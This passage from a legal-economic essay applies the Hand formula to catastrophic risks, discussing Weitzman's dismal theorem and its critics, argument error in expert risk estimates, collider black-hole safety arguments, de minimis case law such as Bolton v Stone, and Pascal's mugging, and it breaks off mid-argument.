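In the first column of losses, a court could ignore the rarest outcomes and still get nearly the right answer. When losses double, where the court stops counting matters only in close cases, because each doubling of the largest loss adds just $1 million to the expected loss. When losses quadruple, the stopping point determines almost the whole result.

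Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses the term "strong tail dominance" for cases in which the best policy keeps changing as a planner takes rarer and rarer events into account. Suppose a planner ignores earthquakes that happen less than once a century and decides to keep buildings 100 meters from a fault. If counting rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the planner can stop at about 100 meters. Under strong tail dominance, the distance would keep growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, so there would be no best distance.

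Comparing two policies can be harder still if a precaution makes some catastrophes less likely and others more likely. In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described the Pasadena game, a gamble whose outcomes alternate between gains and losses. Adding the terms of its expected value in one order gives about 0.69, but adding them in another order can give any number.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

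In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a real danger, climate change, might have an infinite average of this kind. He called his result the dismal theorem.

He began with marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. In his main model it equals 1/C^η, where C is consumption after climate damage, as a fraction of today's, and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption is half of today's, and 10,000 times as much when it is a hundredth.

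Weitzman then considered a single future period about two centuries away. The change in consumption by then, measured on a logarithmic scale, might follow a bell curve of unknown width. People have to infer the width from a limited number of observations and their prior beliefs. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve with a fat tail, meaning that probability falls much more slowly toward the extremes than it does on a bell curve.

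The theorem holds because the value of extra consumption eventually rises faster than this probability falls. Let x be the size of the fall in consumption on the logarithmic scale. The probability shrinks as a power of x, say 1/x¹⁰, while the value of extra consumption grows exponentially, as e²ˣ if η is 2. When x goes from 10 to 20, the probability falls about a thousandfold, but the value of extra consumption rises about 485 million times. More observations would make the probability fall faster, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is still infinite.

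The amount people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future becomes infinite. In the Hand formula, this amount is the benefit of one more step of care. Taken literally, it would justify giving up nearly all of today's income for a little protection.

The result does not depend on the bell curve or the exact formula for utility, but it needs strong assumptions. The value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People's existing knowledge must not rule out consumption falling to any level above zero, however low. Their initial beliefs must also leave enough probability on very wide curves.

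Weitzman avoided a literal infinity by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die, and linking it to the value of a statistical life. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% when it is worth 1,000 times. But the catastrophe he had in mind was the end of civilization or of life on Earth, which presumably calls for a much higher value. The theorem, stated precisely, is that the benefit of protection grows without limit as that value rises. The benefit is finite for any given value, but the answer may then depend on which value is used, and nobody knows how to choose it.

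Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the probabilities of more likely outcomes reveal little about the probabilities of extreme ones. He fitted two curves to the same assumptions about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 7 in 10 million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% on the fat-tailed one, 20,000 times higher.

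Weitzman also acknowledged that, even with a fat tail for temperature, extreme warming can dominate the calculation only if it does far more damage than a standard economic model estimated. That model put the damage from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output. If that happened in two centuries and the economy otherwise grew by 2% a year, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman thought the damage might be far greater.

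### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose model produced the 19% figure, accepted that the theorem follows from its assumptions but thought they were too strong. His first objection concerned the value of consumption near zero. If η is more than 1, as Weitzman usually assumed, losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Society would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the millionth power. This is Johnson's infinite loss again. Nordhaus replied that societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be too expensive to bear.

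Nordhaus also used historical data to check whether the tail is fat enough for the theorem. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its former level shrinks in proportion to cᵏ, the average value of extra consumption is finite when k is greater than η. Nordhaus examined declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the most severe. Taking 3 as a representative figure, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which he considered unrealistically high.

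That threshold seems to be one too high. Nordhaus estimated k from the chance of falling below a given level, but used it in a condition meant for the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower. If k is 3, an η of 3 is enough to make the average infinite, and for the most severe collapses 2.4 is enough. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) reports a range of 1.5 to 4 from other fields of economics, which includes both values. The history is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus thought. It is also a doubtful guide to a global collapse, because a ruined country could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them.

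He also argued that temperature has a limit. From 400,000 years of ice-core records, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, and argued that even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows how much damage such warming would do, so the loss remains practically unlimited.

Nordhaus's most useful point for the Hand formula is that the theorem doesn't include a policy. It values a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, which real precautions can't provide. If no available defense could stop the very largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to whether a defense should be built, however terrible they would be. The strict reading of P leads to the same conclusion. An infinite expected loss therefore doesn't prove that any particular precaution is worth its cost. It would justify almost any price only for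 a precaution that works in the worst cases.

### Pindyck's cap

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat and instead put a limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. He argued that this unit may be worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but not an infinite amount. He suggested that its value might stop rising at the value of a statistical life, or at some multiple of it if future generations are also at stake.

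He tested this in a deliberately simple model, where T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its former level and η is 2. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability distribution for warming, each giving about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The table applies his formulas to several caps. The last two columns show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which would be 1 without warming.

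| Consumption left when the value stops rising | Warming in the model | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 99°C | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.1% | 999°C | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed curve gives the stronger case for reducing emissions. It gives moderately severe warming a higher probability, while the fat-tailed curve's extra probability is above the cap, where additional warming no longer counts for more. Pindyck concluded that economists had paid too much attention to whether the tail is fat and too little to how bad the worst outcomes would be.

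The lower rows support Weitzman, though. The choice of cap beyond 10°C hardly matters with the thin tail, but with the fat tail, moving the cap from 1% to 0.1% of consumption, the two floors in Weitzman's example, makes protection almost five times as valuable. However, the temperatures in those rows would kill everyone long before consumption fell that far, which suggests that much of the infinity comes from the model's mathematical form rather than from anything that could happen to people.

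Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. Suppose there are twelve, including nuclear terrorism and a runaway virus, and that preventing each would be worth 10% of national income if it were the only threat. Society cannot spend 120% of its income, so it must spend less on each. In the Hand formula, B includes the protection against other disasters that society gives up. If each of the twelve had an infinite expected loss, each would justify spending the whole budget, and we could not use the formula to decide how to divide it.

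### Later tests

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, summarize two further replies. Millner (2013) found that the theorem fails once people in the model can reduce their emissions. Horowitz and Lange (2014) found that it fails when people can change how much they save and invest, which keeps the economy from collapsing.

Anthoff and Tol tested the theorem on the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They ran three widely used climate-economy models 100,000 times each and measured how quickly very high estimates became rarer as they increased. Two models, DICE and PAGE, had thin tails. In the third, FUND, the tail was so fat at low discount rates that most of their methods indicated no finite average. At a discount rate of 3%, nearly all the methods indicated a finite average.

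These results partly reflect the modelers' assumptions. PAGE draws its uncertain inputs from ranges with fixed upper and lower limits, so a thin tail is to be expected. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers and could not reject the theorem. They call this "qualified support" in the abstract of the final article, *Testing the dismal theorem*.

Economists still disagree about how to model such extremes. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that Nordhaus's work does not deal properly with extreme climate events, which everyone knows could occur but whose probabilities nobody can pretend to know.

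### Capping the loss or bounding utility

One answer to these infinities is to cap the loss at its largest possible size. A finite population can lose only a finite number of lives, so if extinction is the worst that can happen, L has a maximum and the expected loss is finite. This seems right if only people now alive count. The strongest objection, from Weitzman, is that the choice of cap can then determine the result. The cap is especially hard to choose if future people count, because nobody knows how many there will be.

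The objection has less force when every reasonable cap gives the same answer. If a precaution is worth its cost even at the lowest reasonable cap, or not worth it even at the highest, a court doesn't need to know the true cap. The choice of cap matters only in the cases in between, such as the Brookhaven collider if its risk had been as high as the upper limit calculated by Dar and colleagues.

Another answer is bounded utility, which limits how bad a loss can count as being, rather than how large it can be. Each additional loss gets less weight than the one before, and the weight falls fast enough that the total badness never exceeds a fixed limit. Bernoulli had proposed a milder version, in which an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. That solves his original puzzle, but the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that if utility has no upper limit, payoffs that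 grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite again. If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility, whatever the probabilities.

If badness has an upper limit, very large losses count as almost equally bad. Suppose the badness of D deaths is D/(D + 10 million), which can never exceed 1. A disaster that kills 1 billion people then has a badness of 0.990, and one that kills 8 billion has a badness of 0.999. The last 7 billion deaths add less than the first 100,000. Replacing 10 million with a larger number would move the problem to larger losses, but the curve still has to flatten somewhere if losses have no upper limit.

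Bounded utility also fits badly with negligence law, which treats each victim's injury as a separate loss. It would let a company that endangered a billion people spend far less per person on safety than one that endangered ten, so the precautions owed to each person would depend on how many others might die at the same time. Capping the loss at extinction avoids this because every death up to that point counts in full.

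## How should the probability be set when the experts may be wrong?

Capping the loss makes PL finite, but a court still needs a value for P. For common accidents, it can estimate P from past cases. If a million people a year walk past an open cellar hatch and ten fall in, the chance of a fall is about one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate the probability of humanity's destruction this way, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

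Experts have to estimate the probability of an unlikely catastrophe, and they can disagree widely. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. No such count could settle a dispute about extinction, but Price argues that this is only a difference of degree, because people who manage risks often have only rough and contested expert judgments and must use them when they have to choose. The value of P in the Hand formula therefore depends partly on how much to trust the experts.

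### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include that doubt in the calculation. When experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they mean the chance if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. The experts have estimated P(X | A), the probability of X given A, but a court needs P(X).

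If the disaster happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to the total:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this rule to each case gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(not A), the argument error, is the chance that the reasoning behind the experts' estimate is mistaken. Suppose the experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the argument error is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if the argument fails is also one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total probability (one in a billion × 0.999), and the possibility that it is mistaken adds one in a million (one in 1,000 × one in 1,000). The total is just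 over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the disaster then happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

The table keeps both of these guesses and changes only the experts' figure.

| Experts' figure | Overall probability | Share due to argument error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
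| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| Zero | 1 in a million | 100% |

Argument error hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it can decide a case about an unlikely catastrophe. In the earlier example of the $30 quadrillion experiment, raising the probability from one in a billion to one in a million was enough for the court to grant the injunction instead of refusing it.

The last row applies to the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) cites a magazine interview in which CERN's chief scientist said that officials were told to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. There was some reason for this, because people often mistake an upper limit for an estimate. But even if the probability is zero when the safety argument is sound, the overall probability is still positive because the argument may be unsound.

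### How often are experts wrong?

Ord and colleagues looked at fields where someone has counted the mistakes. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. One statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

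They also distinguish three places where an argument can fail. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The calculation may be right but the model too simple. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the reactions of one form of lithium and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Finally, the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.

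A longer argument is more likely to contain an error. Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to derive from exploding stars their limit of one in 500 million a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, over a million times the limit. Jaffe and colleagues note that the limit could fail if strangelets decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second. Those made in space would then vanish before reaching a star, but one made in a collider might last long enough to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several other gaps, though none affected the theoretical argument that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

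These rates are only a rough guide to how often safety reviews in physics are wrong. A rounding error in a medical paper seldom changes its conclusion, and a review of a famous collider gets more scrutiny than most papers. But many flawed papers are never retracted. The evidence makes it very hard to believe that the chance of a flawed argument is as low as one in a billion, but it doesn't show whether that chance is closer to one in 100 or one in 10,000.

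### Is the last term only a guess?

The chance of disaster if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit this and instead calculate how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, in a world of 6.5 billion people. The chance that the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given that error must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

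This seems too strict. A flaw in a safety argument is not itself evidence of danger, just as a mistake in an engineer's calculations doesn't mean the bridge will fall. Even if the argument that the collider is safe were flawed, a disaster would still require black holes to form, survive, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. The chance could well be far below 0.15%. But any such figure is a guess, and leaving the term out is also a guess, because it amounts to setting the chance at zero.

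A second objection is that no amount of work can reduce the argument error to zero. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can make it very small. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is one in 1,000, the error term falls to one in a billion. The arguments must be independent, however, because two calculations that use the same mistaken theory will fail together.

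An act is not negligent under the Hand formula merely because nobody can prove it safe. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that, since nobody knows of a way in which it could, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. P in the strict sense is therefore zero, because holding on to the pencil does not lower the expected chance of disaster.

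The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar joke about the collider, telling *The New York Times* that it "might make dragons that might eat us up." Quantum mechanics gives almost any event some minute probability. Johnson points out that the critics had described a particular danger, based on theories that physicists themselves had published, and that none of them had relied on that kind of chance. This distinguishes the collider from the pencil, but an inventive objector can still describe a mechanism for almost anything. Price thinks any practical answer has to depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

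Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the experts' estimate of one in a billion should stand, and only a 10% chance that the probability is one in a million, the overall probability is about one in 10 million.

### Evidence from the Earth's survival

Physicists have tried to avoid such guesses by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. Jaffe and colleagues used them to address vacuum decay, the speculation that a violent enough collision could tip empty space into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10 to the 47th comparable collisions have already happened where their effects could have reached us, and RHIC was planned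 to produce about 200 billion over ten years. Dividing the second number by the first puts the risk below 2 in 10 to the 36th.

This reasoning suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only from cases that escaped it. If half of all inhabited planets were destroyed every billion years, about 60 out of 1,000 would last four billion years, and the inhabitants of each would find a perfect safety record. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so they can infer little from its survival about how dangerous the universe is.

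Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence without this bias, such as the survival of objects whose destruction would have left the Earth unharmed. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than twice as old. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, because the decay would reach us at the same time as any light from it.

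For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to form a planet so late, and nearly all observers would live on older planets. They combined this date with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They took the risk from colliders to be at least a thousand times smaller than the natural risk, which puts it below one in a trillion a year.

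Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the date gives no evidence about dangers that begin only once a planet exists, because early and late planets would have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that has not yet formed. Kent seems right about asteroids, strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would ruin a region of space whether or not it contained a planet, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument most for that case.

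Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, which could be as low as ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report. That would raise the limit to one in 10 billion. The chance that the argument is flawed is far higher than either limit, since both depend on a complicated model of how planets form. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom tried to fill the gap in its safety case.

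### How the collider safety arguments changed

The case against a black hole disaster changed twice in nine years, as Johnson sets out.

| Year | Why black holes were thought to be no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make one | In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might |
| 2003 | Any black hole would evaporate at once | In 2004, William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether it would |
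| 2008 | Even a stable black hole would grow too slowly, or would already have destroyed stars that still exist | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and the physicists answered some of his points |

The 1999 argument assumed that space has three dimensions. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, explains the later idea that gravity seems weak because it leaks into tiny extra dimensions. Gravity would then be much stronger at very short distances, perhaps strong enough for the collider to make a microscopic black hole. The 2003 argument relied on Hawking radiation, the particles that a black hole should give off as it loses mass. This radiation should make a black hole from the collider vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, but nobody had confirmed by experiment that it exists.

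CERN then turned to Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They still thought the case for evaporation very strong, but they assumed for the sake of argument that it was wrong. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider's beams. If such collisions can make black holes, nature has already made many of them.
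2. An electrically charged black hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both still exist, so charged black holes are harmless.
3. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through both. In the collider the beams meet head-on, so a black hole might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't rule out this danger.
4. How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance at which extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometers, the black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the Sun to do any damage.
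5. For distances above about 1.5 nanometers, white dwarfs provide the evidence. These burned-out stars pack roughly the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth, so they are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. It would then destroy the star far sooner than it could destroy the Earth.
6. Astronomers have found white dwarfs that are old enough, heavy enough and weakly magnetic enough for cosmic rays to have made black holes in them. Giddings and Mangano name eight, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

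The two ranges of distance overlap, so the argument leaves no gap. It also avoids survivorship bias, because a distant white dwarf could disappear without harming anyone on Earth.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure, in which each argument covers the failure of the one before. A disaster would require black holes to be stable, to lose their charge, and to leave white dwarfs intact while consuming the Earth. But some risk of error remains. Johnson notes that the evidence for five of the eight stars comes from a single 2007 paper, and Giddings and Mangano mention another measurement that gives one of the five a lower mass. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano said that if dangerous black holes could form, the chance that one such star would have survived is below 1 in 10 to the 40th. A wrong measurement or a fault in the theory is far more likely than that.

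Johnson distrusts the safety arguments because physicists kept the conclusion while replacing the reasons for it. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the 2008 review, gave him some support by telling Cartlidge that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion." Ellis meant that the same evidence from cosmic rays answers every new speculation. The history can support both views. Two confident arguments ran into problems within a few years, so the chance that a safety argument in this field is wrong is not tiny. But neither setback revealed a danger, which is some reason to think that the chance of disaster is low even if an argument is wrong.

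### Why the *Daubert* tests help little

A judge who cannot follow the physics has to rely on expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science out of court and listed some factors to consider. Johnson applies these factors to the collider and finds them of little use.

One consideration in setting the probability is whether anyone can test the theory that predicts the catastrophe. Critics of a particle collider fear that it could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The only way to confirm their theory is to destroy the planet, and years of safe running would not prove that the next collision is harmless. A slowly growing black hole could even be inside the Earth already.

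Another is peer review and publication. The *Physical Review* published the paper by Giddings and Mangano, but no journal had published the papers of Plaga and another critic, Otto Rössler. Johnson thinks this difference hardly matters because other scientists examined the critics' papers online. He probably underrates the journal's review, though a few referees could easily miss an error in a paper as long and technical as Giddings and Mangano's.

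General acceptance strongly favors CERN. However, the plaintiffs claim that particle physicists as a group have misjudged the risk of their own experiment, so the physicists' agreement cannot settle the matter. Judges should also consider a method's known or potential rate of error. That rate would be the most useful fact here, but nobody knows it for an argument that physicists have made only once.

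A judge could exclude both sides' experts, but this would end the lawsuit in CERN's favor because the plaintiffs need modern physics too. Without it, there is no reason to fear a black hole.

### Johnson's four-part review

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and process behind a safety argument, which judges understand better than the physics. He offers this as a way to decide whether plaintiffs have raised "serious questions," the older test for a preliminary injunction.

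A judge would begin the review by asking how long the theory has lasted and whether physicists still disagree about it. Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject."

The next factor is the quality of the work, including the number of assumptions, the length of the argument and the reliability of the data. Past mistakes also count, such as those Kent found in the RHIC safety papers.

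The judge would then consider group psychology. People who have spent years on a project may not want to believe that it is dangerous, and a close-knit group may discourage doubt. Johnson cites a search for free quarks in which the calculations closely matched the expected charges. The match disappeared when researchers repeated the analysis with a random number hidden in the data until the end, which kept them from steering toward the expected answer.

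The last issue is the experts' self-interest. Three of the four physicists who reviewed the safety of RHIC planned to do experiments there. Johnson reports that all five members of CERN's 2008 safety group came from CERN's theory division, though Cartlidge counts one outsider. Mangano was one of the five, and Giddings was about to become a visitor at CERN. Johnson says it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety review like this.

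In his 2017 chapter, Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own field with what they say about others. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the collider "essentially nonexistent." But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that unlikely events need attention if their impact could be large. A lawyer could fairly cross-examine her about the difference, but she could answer that the laws of physics are much better tested than those of finance.

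### What could go wrong

Johnson recognizes that if judges stopped every experiment they could not understand, "frivolous objectors" could halt any sufficiently complicated research. The review he proposes doesn't remove this danger. Most work at the frontier of science involves new theory, long calculations, a close-knit team and reviewers who know the people they are reviewing, so an objector could complain of all four in a harmless experiment.

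The four parts help a judge estimate the chance that the safety argument is wrong, but give her almost no help in estimating the chance of disaster if it is. If she relied on them alone, she would be treating an unreliable reassurance as evidence of danger. To avoid this, she would also have to ask the objectors to explain how the disaster could plausibly happen, and apply the same four tests to their theory, calculations and motives.

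The review could also discourage good safety work. Giddings and Mangano's paper is long and complicated partly because they considered so many ways they could be wrong, yet Johnson counts its complexity against it. He also criticizes CERN for changing its arguments, although a laboratory could avoid that criticism by never re-examining the question.

Physicists raised other objections when Cartlidge asked them about the proposal. A CERN spokesman said that the safety studies had gone through peer review and that outside scientists sat on the committee that endorsed them. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, feared that a trial would give weak arguments too much weight and leave a project's fate to "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact." Ellis did not see how a court could avoid deciding whether the science was right.

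Kent proposes that independent experts assess an experiment before anyone builds it, against a risk limit agreed in advance. Ord and colleagues suggest two teams, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other to show that the danger is real. Such a review is itself a precaution, so the Hand formula applies to it. Like a year's delay at RHIC, it can be worth its cost even if it has only a small chance of finding a real danger in time. A laboratory could therefore be negligent for skipping the review even if running the experiment would be reasonable.

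## May very small probabilities be ignored?

The Hand formula counts any chance of disaster, however small, whereas a court with a de minimis threshold treats any risk below a certain probability as zero. A threshold would keep out far-fetched claims, but it would also let people run small risks of enormous harm without being liable for negligence.

### Cricket balls and burning oil

The usual precedent for ignoring a small risk is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which the House of Lords excused a cricket club after a ball hit Bessie Stone outside her house. Lord Porter noted that about six balls had reached the road in 38 years, so the club knew it could happen again. But he said the possibility of injury was not enough to make the club negligent, because otherwise nobody could safely drive a car or fly a plane. The injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. Lord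 Reid, who refused to weigh the cost of precautions, applied a similar test. Casebriefs' *Bolton v. Stone*, a study guide, gives the test as whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking only of safety, would have thought it right to do nothing.

The risk in *Bolton* was small for an ordinary accident, but much larger than the estimated risk of a collider disaster. Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years. If one in 100 of them hit somebody, which is only a guess, the club would injure someone about once in 630 years. Posner's guess for the RHIC collider, one in 10 million a year, is about 16,000 times lower. A court that read *Bolton* as setting a threshold on probability alone would therefore have to clear the collider without considering the possible loss. Lord Reid did not go that far, because he also considered how serious an injury might be.

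English courts still follow *Bolton*. In a recent case, a trial judge awarded a woman £16,911.84 for an accident near a cricket pitch because he thought that the defendant should have warned her and that *Bolton* did not apply (appeal judgment, The National Archives). Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the High Court reaffirmed *Bolton* in November 2020.

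Lord Reid returned to small risks in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), an Australian case that the Privy Council decided in London. Engineers on a freighter carelessly let a large quantity of fuel oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted around two ships under repair, and sparks from the welders set it on fire. The trial judge found that such oil was very hard to ignite on water and would burn there only in exceptional circumstances, so he held that the engineers had not been negligent.

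The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid reasoned that a sensible person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing and letting it continue broke the law and wasted oil. In the Hand formula, B was zero or less, so any probability above zero required the precaution. A fixed threshold could have excused the engineers because it takes no account of B.

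### The gravity of the evil

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), decided the same year as *Bolton*, the US Supreme Court applied a version of the Hand formula to political speech. The government had prosecuted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the government's violent overthrow. Under the older test, the government could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger." Hand heard the first appeal, in 1950, and restated the question as whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified the restriction on speech. He upheld the convictions. The Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to two, and Chief Justice Vinson's leading opinion adopted Hand's test.

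In this version, L is the harm from a revolution, P is its probability, and B is the value of the suppressed speech. Critics objected that a large enough harm could justify suppressing speech that had almost no chance of causing it. Suppose that silencing a small party does $1 billion of damage to political life and that a revolution would do $100 trillion. The test allows the government to silence the party if the chance of revolution is above one in 100,000. Every group that preaches revolution threatens the same loss, so the test protects few of them, even if they have almost no hope of succeeding. Justice Douglas pointed out in his dissent that Communism had won very little support in the United States.

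Given the international tension of 1948, Hand considered the danger about as probable as it could be short of war, so he did not think he was dealing with a tiny probability. But he and Vinson used the probability of the evil itself, not the amount by which the convictions would reduce it. On the strict reading of P, the government would have had to show that jailing eleven people made a revolution less likely, though jailing them might also have won them sympathy.

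The Supreme Court later gave up this kind of balancing. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Like the rule in *Winter* that a plaintiff must show likely harm, this test requires a minimum probability, however severe the harm would be.

### Pascal's mugging

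The view that alarmed the critics of *Dennis* is known in decision theory as fanaticism. It holds that any probability, however tiny, of a large enough outcome can outweigh a moderate outcome that is certain. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue from 2009. A mugger stops Pascal in an alley but has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he offers to use magic powers to reward Pascal for handing over his wallet.

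Pascal doesn't believe the mugger, but he can't be certain that the man is lying. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. The expected gain is 1,000 days, which is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. If he had thought the chance was a million times lower, the mugger could have promised a million times more. Unlike Pascal's wager, the mugging needs no infinite reward, so ruling out infinite values does not prevent it.

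A plaintiff could try the same thing in court. She could allege that a bakery's new oven will destroy the Earth and, if the judge thinks this too improbable, add a trillion other inhabited planets. One reply is that larger claims are less believable, but this works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the alleged loss grows. The plaintiff can easily increase the alleged loss, while it is hard to say exactly how much less credible each increase makes her claim. A better reply is the one about the pencil: if nobody knows of a way in which the oven could destroy planets, P in the strict sense is zero. That reply doesn't help when the plaintiff describes a mechanism supported by some real evidence.

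### How small steps lead to fanaticism

Most people would refuse to pay the mugger. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to refuse consistently. In the paper's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%.

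| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 to the 1,000th | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10 to the 50,000th | Less than 1 in 10 to the 21st |

After 50,000 trades the person is almost certain to die that night. The argument has three steps:

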